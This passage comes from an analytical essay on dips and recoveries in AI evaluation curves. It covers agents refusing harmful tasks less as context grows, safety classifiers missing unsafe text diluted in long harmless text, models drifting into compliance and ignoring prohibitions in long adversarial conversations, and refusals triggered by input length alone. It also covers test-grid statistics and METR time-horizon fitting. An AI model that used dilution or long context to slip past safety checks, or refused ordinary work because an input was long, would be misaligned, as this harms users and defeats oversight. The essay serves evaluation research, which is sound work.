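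This reversal is also not a valley in safety. Capability kept declining between 200,000 and 800,000 tokens, so the drop in refusals didn't make the agent as dangerous as it was without padding. The product formula fits these results well. It predicts a harm score of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 at 200,000 tokens, which matches the threefold decrease the study found. At 800,000 tokens, the agent did about equally well on harmful and harmless tasks, as the formula predicts if it had almost stopped refusing.

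DeepSeek-V3.1's result looks like a valley in safety, but the evidence is weaker. Its refusal rate was between 10% and 20% in most categories at every padding length, which leaves little room for harm to rise. If refusals fell from 20% to 10% and the agent completed 80% of what it attempted, the harm score would rise from 0.64 to 0.72, equivalent to three or four tasks out of 44. The observed rise appeared in several categories, but each has only five or six tasks. The exact lengths are also unclear, because the study reports a result for DeepSeek with 200,000 tokens of padding but lists its context window as 128,000.

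If the peak is real, it has a different cause from the one in the hypothetical example. DeepSeek's performance on harmless tasks fell by only 10 points, so most of the change must have come from refusals, which fell and then rose. The study doesn't show whether the model changed how it decided to refuse.

The abstract puts Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the results section says it was half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. The difference hardly affects the estimate of harm, because an agent that scores zero on harmless tasks will probably fail at harmful ones too. Grok's refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens and its abilities held up until 50,000, so harm could have peaked in between. Refusals alone would suggest that Grok became much more dangerous, but its harm score stayed near the unpadded level until its abilities collapsed.

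These curves come from tests that placed random tokens after the task. Such padding is easy to control, but a working agent is more likely to have a long record of coherent text before its current task. Both models in the position test, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task. GPT-4.1-nano also completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction rather than random tokens. Tests with random padding could therefore underestimate harm at long context lengths.

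Agents also sometimes made several tool calls before declining to go on, and the harm score gives partial credit for those steps. The simple product treats every refusal as harmless, so it underestimates harm in these cases. Such late refusals were a small share of the total, but their share grew with context length, especially for Grok.

### Refusals that may not be about safety

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals on long inputs. This is plausible given *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tested how models handle a question with a false premise as the context grows. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 78.8% by 512,000 tokens. The models were no more likely to accept the false premise, so a test that counted only wrong answers would have missed the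 change.

A similar difference appears between small and large coding tasks. *Willing but Unable* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of requests for short pieces of code but about three quarters of requests for larger applications. The paper also points out that a model that refuses everything looks the same from outside as one that can't do the task.

A model that refuses because the input is long causes less harm at that length, but it also stops being useful. Its refusals may disappear if the user shortens the text or if a later version handles long inputs better. Comparing refusal rates on harmful and harmless tasks at the same length helps show whether length or harm is causing the refusals. If both refusal rates rise as the input grows, the model is probably reacting to the length rather than the harm.

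### Safety classifiers miss diluted text

Many services also use a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short unsafe passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and tested 13 classifiers, two of them in both strict and loose modes. The combined texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. The table gives the percentage of unsafe texts caught.

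| Words | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 73 | 61 | 44 | 31 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64 | 47 | 17 | 22 | 25 |

The main cause is dilution, meaning that the unsafe share of the text shrinks. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. They also examined the internals of six classifiers on the ordinary long texts. As the harmless text grew, attention to the unsafe passage and the tendency towards the "unsafe" label both weakened.

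Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, but NemotronGuardV2 is an exception. Its detection rate rose from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768. There were about 2,200 unsafe texts at each length, so the rise is very unlikely to be noise, even after correcting for picking one classifier out of 15. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms at the longer length, so it wasn't just labelling more of everything as unsafe. This is stronger evidence of a dip and partial recovery than either reversal in *When Refusals Fail*. However, the recovery is small, its cause is unknown, and the classifier still missed three quarters of the unsafe texts at the greatest length.

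A fix applied only to long texts could also create a valley. Chen and colleagues found that detection improves if the classifier checks a long text in short chunks and flags the whole text when any chunk looks unsafe. For six classifiers, the average F1 score at 8,192 words rose from 53% without chunks to 79% with 128-word chunks. At 16,384 words, it rose from 49% to 78%. A service that used chunks only for texts above 8,192 words would therefore score 83% at 256 words, 53% at 8,192 and 78% at 16,384, with a switching loss of 26 points at 8,192 words. Using chunks at every length would avoid this valley and lower the score at 256 words by less than a point.

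General-purpose models have the same difficulty with diluted text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models often estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well but picked the wrong ones.

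When the same study varied the harmful share of the text instead, a combined score for harmful and harmless sentences peaked at about 25%. Detection of harmful sentences kept improving up to 50%, the highest share tested, but the models also mislabelled more harmless ones. These two steady trends combined to produce the peak, as with harm in the first table.

### Harmful aims that a text only implies

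In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests stated openly in a text with harmful aims that a model must infer from it. They tested 15 models on 100 requests, each with three implied versions that require different kinds of inference. When the request was explicit, the average share of safe responses fell only from 100% with no added context to 95% at 64,000 tokens, although Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. The table shows the average share of safe responses across the three implied versions.

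| Context length (tokens) | 0 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |

Average safety fell between 0 and 16,000 tokens and then hardly changed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 partly recovered at 64,000 tokens in all three versions. GPT-5.1's 11-point recovery would have a p-value of about 0.5% if its 300 results at each length were independent, but they aren't, because the same 100 requests appear in each version. Testing 15 models also gave 15 chances to find such a pattern. The recovery is worth retesting, but it is not yet good evidence of a valley. With only three lengths tested, the worst point could be anywhere between 0 and 64,000 tokens.

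Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim, so a model could score as safe by refusing or by failing to work out what the text implied. GPT-5.1 might have recovered because it refused more often or because it understood less. Models were good at working out similar harmless aims, which suggests that inability was not the main reason for safe responses. More reasoning also led to more refusals. Separate refusal and success rates for GPT-5.1 at 16,000 and 64,000 tokens would show whether its willingness or its ability changed.

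### Long conversations

A context can also grow as a conversation continues. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open-weight models talk to a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful request. Across two requests, one about specialized medical advice and one about weapons, 85–100% of the models' first replies were safe. This fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the 51st. Safety declined quickly at first and then more gradually, with no lasting recovery.

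The user kept up the pressure and the model's earlier concessions stayed in the context, so length was not the only thing that changed. The user's messages became milder later in the conversations, but the models' replies did not become safer again. Salmani and Lewis suggest that once a model starts complying with a request, its earlier replies make it more likely to continue. Padding tests don't measure this effect because the added text contains none of the model's concessions.

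The decline may be steeper than measured. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the judge, Llama Guard 4, caught 56% of unsafe texts of 256 words but only 7% of those of 32,768 words. If it read the whole conversation each time, rather than each reply alone, it probably missed more unsafe replies towards the end.

As a conversation grows, models can also stop following some instructions from the company that deploys them. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) studied 12 models and found that obedience to prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Obedience to instructions that required an action stayed at 100%, so a test that checked only those instructions would have missed the decline. Gamage's explanation is that performing a required action leaves examples in the conversation for the model to imitate, whereas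 obeying a prohibition leaves no visible trace.

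## What the cases share and where they differ

Performance falls and then recovers in several of these cases, but for different reasons. A tester who knows the reason can predict where the dip will be and whether it will move when developers change the system. The table compares the main cases. An octave is one doubling of the quantity on the axis.

| Case and axis | What changes along the axis | Does performance recover? | What makes the switch | Evidence for the cause | Width of the band |
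|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, prompt length | Position encoding | Yes, judging by the code and user reports | Software, at 4,096 tokens | Strong | 0.004–0.97 octaves, depending on reply length |
| Early ascent, number of examples | Reliance on known tasks, then learning | Yes, in theory and in small networks | The network, gradually | Strong in theory, weak in large models | Over 5 octaves in the worked example |
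| PaLM on Hindsight Neglect, model size | Which task the model can do | Yes | Nothing, as each size is a separate model | Moderate | About 6 octaves |
| Qwen2.5-7B on coding, distillation examples | From short answers to long reasoning | Yes | Training | Fairly good | Ends between 1,000 and 10,000 examples |
| 3-SAT, clauses per variable | Difficulty of the problem | Yes, with up to 10 variables | No switch needed | Fairly good for R1; other models probably used shortcuts | Centred near 4.3, narrower in larger formulas |
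| GPT-4.1 models on *RELIC*, string length | From rules to guessing | No | The model | Strong | No band |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition, number of digits | Perhaps the algorithm | Erratic | Perhaps the model | Weak | Unknown |
| o3 on long stories, document length | Nothing known | Apparently | Nothing known | None, as the dip may be noise | One or two tested lengths |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 on harmful tasks, padding length | Refusals, and ability slightly | Harm rises, then returns | Unknown | Weak | From no padding to near the context limit |

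### Five causes of a dip

In the mixture model, the slope of a system's accuracy is

A′ = (1 − s) h′ + s g′ + s′ (g − h).

The causes differ in which of these terms produces the recovery.

In a late switch, it is the third term, because the system moves to a method that was already better. The table has no clear example of a language model doing this by itself. The nearest candidate is in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026), which gave a small DeepSeek reasoning model maths problems in eight languages and told it to reason and answer in the language of the question. On the easiest Swahili problems, the model reasoned in Swahili 90% of the time and got 4.5% right. On problems one level harder, it reasoned in Swahili only 2% of the time and got 35.7% right. In Telugu, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 41.9% with a similar change of language.

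If the language the model drifted into works at least as well on easy problems as on harder ones, following the instruction lowered its score on the easiest Swahili problems by at least 31 points. This isn't a valley because the test had no easier level at which the model did well. The test had only four levels of difficulty, each with different questions, so differences between the questions could also explain some of the rise in score.

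A hard band can cause a dip without any switch between methods. Most methods get worse inside the band and better beyond it, so the first two terms produce the recovery, and the switching loss can be zero throughout. The mixture model still holds, but it doesn't explain the dip. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 wrote more reasoning in the hard region of 3-SAT, where a solver also takes longest, which is another way its behaviour fits this cause.

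When a system adopts a misleading rule first, its wrong answers will match that rule far more often than random errors would. A tester can check for this inside any suspected valley by scoring answers against both rules, as Lin and Lee did when they compared GPT-4's sums with ordinary addition and the altered rule. In early ascent, the mixture model can describe the curve, but the recovery comes from a method that improves as examples accumulate. Distractor tasks are harder to classify because larger models may both attempt the real task more often and do it better. In distillation, a related case, the model adopts a good method before it can carry it out reliably.

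Cases where two opposed trends multiply, as with harm and context length, are also mixtures. If safety is defined as 1 minus harm, refusing scores 1 at every length and attempting the task scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is the success rate. As context grows, safety first falls because the model refuses less, then recovers because its attempts fail more often. The recovery therefore does not show that the model has moved to a safer method. Even the change in refusals may not come from the model, because Hadeliya and colleagues note that the services they used to access the models may have added their own safety filters.

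Phi-3 is the only case that breaks the formula, because its output was worse than either method would have produced alone. Describing it requires a third state:

A = (1 − s − x) h + s g + x b,

where *x* is the share of output produced in the mixed state and *b* is the accuracy of that output. If *b* is near zero, the dip can be deep even when the switch comes at exactly the right size.

### Four tests that tell the causes apart

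| Cause | Force one method at every size | Move the switch point | Compare with a reference solver | Hold difficulty fixed and vary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late switch | The general method shows no dip; the heuristic falls and stays low | The lower edge of the dip stays and the upper edge moves | The solver's work has no peak in the band | The dip remains if length triggers the switch |
| Mixed state | Neither method shows the dip | The whole dip moves | No peak | The dip remains if length triggers the switch |
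| Misleading rule first | The right rule shows no dip | There is no fixed point to move, but clearer evidence for the right rule shortens the dip | No peak | Padding alone produces no dip |
| Hard band | The dip remains | No effect | The solver's work peaks in the band | The dip disappears |
| Two opposed trends | If the model always attempts the task, harm only declines | There is no switch, but changing either trend moves the peak in harm | Success on matching harmless tasks declines steadily | The peak in harm remains |

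Phi-3's users have already tried forcing one method, and the gibberish stopped when a participant in einsteiner1983's discussion removed the short factors.

This result alone would also fit a late switch. But a late switch causes errors before the change of method, while the old method is failing, and Phi-3's output became gibberish only after the change. A patch on Hugging Face targets the mixed state by keeping the threshold but recomputing the stored keys when a reply crosses it. If such a repair removes the dip, the leftover keys caused it.

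Wei and colleagues came close to making PaLM use a particular method when they added written reasoning to the worked example. Scores on Modus Tollens became nearly perfect at every model size, and scores on Negation QA rose with size instead of dipping. Scores on Redefine also rose with size, but only because the smaller models did worse than they had without the reasoning. A tester should therefore compare the scores as well as the shapes of the curves. Wei and colleagues also warn against simply measuring how well models do the distractor task, since that ability may affect the real task in more than one way.

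A tester also needs to confirm which method the model is using, and inputs on which the two methods give different answers can help. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used plausible and implausible sentences of increasing grammatical complexity. A model that guesses from meaning should do well only on the plausible ones. Without explicit reasoning, Claude answered 99.2% of easy questions correctly for plausible sentences and 95.4% for implausible ones at the lowest level of complexity. At the highest level, those figures fell to 80.9% and 43.0%. The growing gap is good evidence that Claude relied more on meaning as the grammar got harder.

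Moving the switch point shows whether a dip comes from a late switch or a mixed state. In the opening example, switching earlier lowers the dip's upper edge, but the lower edge stays at about size 11, where the heuristic becomes the worse method. In Phi-3, lowering the threshold to 2,048 tokens would move the entire failing band. With 500-token replies, it would run from 1,548 to 2,048 tokens instead of 3,596 to 4,096.

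A similar test is possible when no one has set a threshold. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) studied how the error of classical machine-learning methods changes with the amount of training data. Linear discriminant analysis, which sorts rows of a table into classes, had a peak in error where the number of training examples roughly equalled the number of features (columns) in the table. Tables with more columns therefore have their peak at a larger number of training examples, as theory predicts. A dip in a language model's performance would be much easier to explain if its position shifted with some measurable property than if it were seen only at a single length.

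A reference solver helps identify a hard band, although Verma's results show that problems that are hard for a solver aren't always hard for a model. Where there is no solver, other models can serve as a rough reference. On *RELIC*, Petty and colleagues found that most models agreed on which grammars and strings were hard, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the problems themselves. But two models can also share a dip because they use the same shortcut. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini agreed mainly with each other, probably because both tended to answer "yes".

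A tester can vary length while holding difficulty fixed by adding irrelevant text to the same problem, as Du and colleagues did. Adding text to an easy 3-SAT formula should not reproduce the dip at 4.267 clauses per variable, because the formula itself stays easy. A tester can also use padding to keep the length fixed while varying the difficulty. In River Crossing, both controls would also require keeping the boat the same size.

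### How common valleys are

Most measured curves simply decline. On *CL-bench*, most models solved about 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% with contexts above 32,000. *BeyondBench* describes two patterns as problems grow, gradual decline and sudden collapse, neither of which includes a recovery. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, built 40 questions, each with 30 versions that required 1 to 30 repetitions of the same operation. They tested 11 reasoning models and concluded that most followed a reasonably steady trend.

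The best-documented changes in models' methods lead to worse performance. The GPT-4.1 models switched from following rules to guessing on *RELIC* and did not recover. Claude's accuracy on the hardest questions in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* fell from 44.5% to 18.0% for plausible sentences, with only a small rise along the way. Explicit reasoning raised the final score to 58.8%, so Claude had a better method but could not use it with reasoning switched off.

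Valleys of this kind are probably rare, because the model must have a method that works on large inputs, use it there, and yet fail to use it on medium ones. When a task is hard enough that the quick method fails, it is often too hard for the general method as well. Long inputs also make most methods less accurate, which can cancel out any gain from switching to the general method.

Defenders of the idea can reply that many published grids are too coarse to show a valley. For example, *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) had models identify types of player from records of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds of a game. It fitted straight lines to the results and found that accuracy fell with input length for every model, but a straight line cannot represent a dip. Summarizing the results from a dense grid can also hide a valley. Zhang, Sun and colleagues averaged each model's results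 over the 40 questions, which would smooth out dips that occurred at different steps in different questions. They then used a rank correlation, which is −1 if accuracy falls at every step. If accuracy fell steadily over 30 steps except for a plunge to its lowest value at step 10, the correlation would still be −0.91.

Some evidence from outside language models suggests that finer grids reveal more valleys. An earlier version of the *LCDB* database had two training-set sizes per octave, and the new one has eight. The share of curves with a statistically significant irregularity rose from 8.1% to 14.3%. The share with valleys, where error rises and then falls again, rose from 2.5% to 4.4%, and the share that got worse without recovering rose from 4.6% to 7.1%.

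This comparison overstates the effect of the finer grid alone, because the datasets and learning methods also changed. The statistical test could also flag up to 5% of curves by chance, so the 4.4% figure doesn't establish how common valleys are. The rate of irregularities ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58.1% for the sigmoid support vector machine, so a rate for classical methods is a poor guide to the rate for language models.

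The reply about coarse grids weakens the evidence against valleys without providing evidence for them. Suppose 5% of model-task combinations have a valley, and a coarse grid misses nine out of ten of those valleys. If a test on that grid finds no dip, the chance of a valley falls only from 5% to 4.5%. With a finer grid that misses one in ten, it would fall to 0.5%. Finding no dip can't raise the chance above 5% with either grid. A gap between two test points could also hide a peak.

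Some evaluations also test sizes closely enough to provide evidence against valleys. *RELIC* covered every length from 1 to 50. *PRIME* (2026) tested the N-Queens puzzle, where queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none can attack another, on boards from 4×4 to 12×12. Most models' accuracy declined steadily as the boards grew. The exception was Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had local peaks of 97% at size 8 and 93% at size 10, with a dip at size 9. *PRIME* suggests that the model's training may favour certain sizes. Eight queens is the classic version of the puzzle, so the model may also have memorized solutions to it. In that case, the dip would come from unusually good performance at size 8 rather than a badly timed switch at size 9.

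On present evidence, valleys that occur because a language model changes its method are probably rare, and none of these studies clearly demonstrates one. The evidence is stronger for valleys that come from software thresholds or from the problem itself. The cases in the first table can't show how common valleys are, because most of them drew attention by looking unusual. To estimate that, researchers would need to choose models and tasks without regard to their curves, test them at closely spaced sizes, and repeat the test wherever a dip appeared.

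## How often a coarse grid misses a valley

A test can find a valley only if at least one test point falls inside it and the drop there stands out from noise. The hit probability is the chance that a point falls inside the valley, and the detection power is the chance that such a point shows a clear drop. Both are easy to calculate, and for many published grids at least one is low.

### The chance of a hit

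Suppose a valley is *w* octaves wide and the tested lengths are *h* octaves apart. If the valley is equally likely to start anywhere between two neighbouring test points, it reaches the upper one only if it starts within *w* octaves of it. The hit probability is therefore

min(1, w/h).

A tester can also draw *k* lengths at random from a range of *R* octaves, with every octave equally likely (a log-uniform distribution). Each draw misses the valley with probability 1 − w/R, so the chance of at least one hit is

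1 − (1 − w/R)ᵏ.

A valley from 18,000 to 28,000 tokens is log₂(28/18), or about 0.64, octaves wide. A grid of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens misses it because the valley lies between 16,000 and 32,000. The grid's gaps are one octave, so it would hit a randomly placed valley of the same width 64% of the time. If lengths are instead drawn at random on a log scale between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, a range of five octaves, at least one falls in the 18,000 to 28,000 valley 56% of the time with six lengths and 93% of the time with 20.

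| Width of valley | Even grid, one octave apart, random start | 6 random lengths | 20 random lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 octaves (as in Phi-3 with 500-token replies) | 19% | 21% | 54% |
| 0.64 octaves | 64% | 56% | 93% |
| 2 octaves | 100% | 95% | Almost 100% |

An even grid with a random start covers this range with only five lengths, yet it is more likely to find the 0.64-octave valley than six independent draws are, because independent draws can land close together and leave wide gaps elsewhere. With ten lengths half an octave apart, the even grid is certain to find this valley, while ten independent draws would find it 74% of the time.

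### Why powers of two repeat the same blind spots

Many long-context tests use powers of two or round numbers close to them. Zeng and colleagues, for example, tested 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, then three longer lengths, so they would also have missed a valley from 18,000 to 28,000. If ten studies use the same grid, they all miss the valley, and their agreement makes the untested lengths look safer than they are. If three studies each started a one-octave grid at its own random point, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them tested a length inside the valley.

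Engineers also tend to set software thresholds at powers of two, so the assumption that a valley could start anywhere may be wrong for valleys those thresholds cause. A band that starts just above 4,096 tokens and is less than an octave wide can't contain 8,192. A band that ends at 4,096, like Phi-3's, may contain a test at 4,096 or miss it by a few tokens, depending on how the tester counts the reply.

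### How many items each length needs

To tell accuracy *p₁* at one length from *p₂* at another, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual formula for the number of items at each length is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where *p̄* is the average of *p₁* and *p₂*.

| Difference to detect | Items at each of two lengths |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 90% against 60% | 32 |
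| Accuracy of 90% against 80% | 199 |
| Harm rate of 1% against 5% | 284 |
| Harm rate of 1% against 2% | About 2,300 |

Fiction.liveBench's 36 questions are just enough for the first row and far too few for the others. Rare harms are especially easy to miss. If a model responds harmfully to 5% of requests in some range of lengths, a tester who tries 32 requests in that range has a 19% chance of seeing no harmful response.

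These numbers assume that the tester chose the two lengths in advance. Someone who checks ten lengths for a dip needs a stricter threshold, and a Bonferroni correction raises the 32 items to 54. Comparing one length with all the others pooled takes fewer items at that length, if accuracy is level across the others.

### More lengths or more items

With a fixed number of items, testing more lengths leaves fewer items for each length. Suppose a tester can run 240 items between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens and uses an even grid with a random start. The valley is 0.64 octaves wide and lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%. The table compares one length inside the valley with one outside it, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

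| Lengths | Items at each | Chance of a hit | Power after a hit | Chance of finding the valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 25% | Over 99% | 25% |
| 4 | 60 | 51% | 97% | 50% |
| 8 | 30 | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| 16 | 15 | 100% | 47% | 47% |

With two or four lengths, the tester measures each one precisely but usually has a large chance of missing the valley. Sixteen lengths look worse than eight only because the table treats each length separately. The sixteen lengths are spaced 0.31 octaves apart, so at least two fall inside the valley. Comparing that pair with a pair outside the valley brings the power back to 78%.

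On average, about 31 of the 240 items fall inside the valley, however the tester divides them among lengths. With two lengths, the number is usually zero and occasionally 120, while with 16 it is always at least 30. It therefore makes sense to add lengths until the gaps between them are as narrow as the narrowest valley worth finding. Extra lengths beyond that do little harm if the tester pools results from neighbouring lengths, although searching for the worst group of neighbours adds comparisons that the tester has to correct for.

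For rare harms, 240 items are too few, however they are divided among the lengths. Distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 5% rate at each of eight lengths takes about 2,270 items in total.

### Summaries that hide a valley

Even when a tester samples a valley and collects enough data there, the average score can hide it. A model that scores 90% at seven lengths and 60% at the eighth averages about 86%, the same as a model that scores 86% at every length.

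Wide bins also make valleys harder to detect. When a bin of *b* octaves contains the whole valley, the apparent depth is the true depth times *w*/*b*. In a bin from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the 30-point valley in the example shrinks to about 10 points, and detecting it takes more than 200 items per bin instead of 32.

Fitting a curve that can only fall removes the recovery. Suppose the scores at five lengths are 90%, 90%, 60%, 90% and 90%. The least-squares curve that never rises is 90%, 90%, 80%, 80% and 80%, so a 30-point valley becomes a 10-point drop with no recovery.

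### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, so the length axis is closer to difficulty than to the number of tokens. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the time a skilled person needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

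For each model, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to success against the logarithm of task length *t*:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model does better on short tasks than on long ones overall, β is positive and the fitted curve falls at every length, regardless of the model's results at any particular length.

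The table shows the fit for a hypothetical model with a valley at 16 minutes, with equal weight on each length.

| Task length | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 4.3 hours | 17 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 95% | 60% | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| Logistic fit | 91% | 81% | 65% | 44% | 25% |

The fitted horizon is about 2.8 hours. If the model scored 90% at 16 minutes instead, the horizon would be about 3.9 hours. Someone who saw only the 2.8-hour horizon would conclude that the model was somewhat less capable in general, and would not know that it fails on 40% of 16-minute tasks.

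The fit can also err in the other direction. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as passed. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

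### How METR's tasks are spread over length

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

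The previous version, Time Horizon 1.1, is documented in more detail. For its release in January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the rest were estimated. The shortest task takes one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours, a range of about 17 octaves with an average of 13 or 14 tasks in each.

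At that density, a valley 0.64 octaves wide would contain about nine tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, but repeated runs add less information than new tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, six runs of one task give only about as much information as 1.4 independent tasks. The nine tasks would then be equivalent to about 12 independent ones, far fewer than the 32 needed to tell a 60% success rate from 90% by comparing the valley with an equally wide band beside it.

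Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same kind of dependence across 26 models. All runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Errors in the task lengths would blur a narrow valley further. METR found that 80% of its estimated lengths were within a factor of four, or two octaves, of the true length. Under METR's model of these errors, a task that belongs in a 0.64-octave band has about a 17% chance of being listed there if its length is an estimate, and about a 41% chance if its length is based on four successful timed attempts.

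### Criticism of the curve and METR's replies

Nguyen and Fithian used one flexible curve for all the models to relate human time to difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for the models than a 2-minute one. METR's logistic curve does not flatten there. The new fit predicted held-out results better, and it moved some models' horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

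Nguyen and Fithian's curve can't rise either, so it would also turn a shallow dip and recovery into a flat stretch. They plot observed success rates for comparison, but in bins that each cover a factor of four in time (two octaves). The individual tasks in the curve's flat region had roughly equal estimated difficulty, so a plateau is the simpler explanation and the flat region isn't evidence of a valley.

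METR had already tried several alternatives to the logistic curve, including two that can rise, a local regression and a rolling average. The local regression predicted held-out results about as well as the standard curve, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. Allowing the curve to rise therefore didn't clearly improve predictions, which is mild evidence against wide valleys in these data. It is much weaker evidence against narrow valleys, because the local regression used half the data for each point and the rolling average covered two octaves.

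Other critics focus on the horizon's size. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objects that METR treats human times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Accounting for those failures raised horizons by 28–47%, while their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's own measurements.

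METR accepts much of this. In its March note, it says that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, but that these estimates mostly stay within its wide confidence intervals. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. For example, in the January update, changing the tasks and testing software raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for a version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

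In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, also doesn't take the 12-hour horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip reports that one of the chart's creators has argued that its central findings hold up despite criticism of the method. That may well be true of the long-term trend, which doesn't depend on the exact shape of each model's curve. A search for valleys does depend on that shape, so it should start from the individual task results, which METR publishes, rather than the horizons.

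### Adding a second axis

Even a clear dip at one task length in METR's results could come from the mix of tasks, because tasks also vary in topic and "messiness", and one type may happen to be common at that length. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, a tester has to vary both, so every combination of length and difficulty level needs its own items.

| Lengths × difficulty levels | Cells | Items at 32 per cell | Items at 284 per cell |
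|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 1 | 5 | 160 | 1,420 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 800 | 7,100 |
| 10 × 5 | 50 | 1,600 | 14,200 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 3,200 | 28,400 |

Halving the spacing on both axes quadruples the number of cells, and adding a third axis multiplies it again. Splitting the 10 × 5 grid by eight categories of harm would give 400 cells, but AgentHarm's public test set has only 44 tasks.

Averaging over difficulty requires less testing but can hide the valley. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% at only one of five difficulty levels, the average falls by 6 points. Detecting a drop that small takes about 490 items at each length, instead of 32 for the 30-point drop.

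Testers who sample at random don't have to fill every cell, but the failing region is now a smaller share of the space. A valley that covers 0.64 octaves of a five-octave length range and one fifth of the difficulty range takes up about 2.5% of it. Twenty random combinations of length and difficulty would hit that valley 40% of the time, compared with 93% if it extended across all difficulty levels. Reaching 93% again takes about 105 combinations, unless the tester uses early results to decide where to test next.

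## Ways to search for a narrow failing band

A tester who can run only a limited number of tests can improve the odds of finding a valley by choosing the test points well. The simplest method fixes every point in advance. Other methods choose points using knowledge of the software or results from earlier tests.

### Jittered sampling

In jittered sampling, the tester divides the range of lengths into equal intervals on a log scale and draws one random length from each. If each interval ends at twice the length where it starts, the range from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens has five intervals, and the tester might draw 5,100, 13,900, 19,400, 47,000 and 101,000 tokens.

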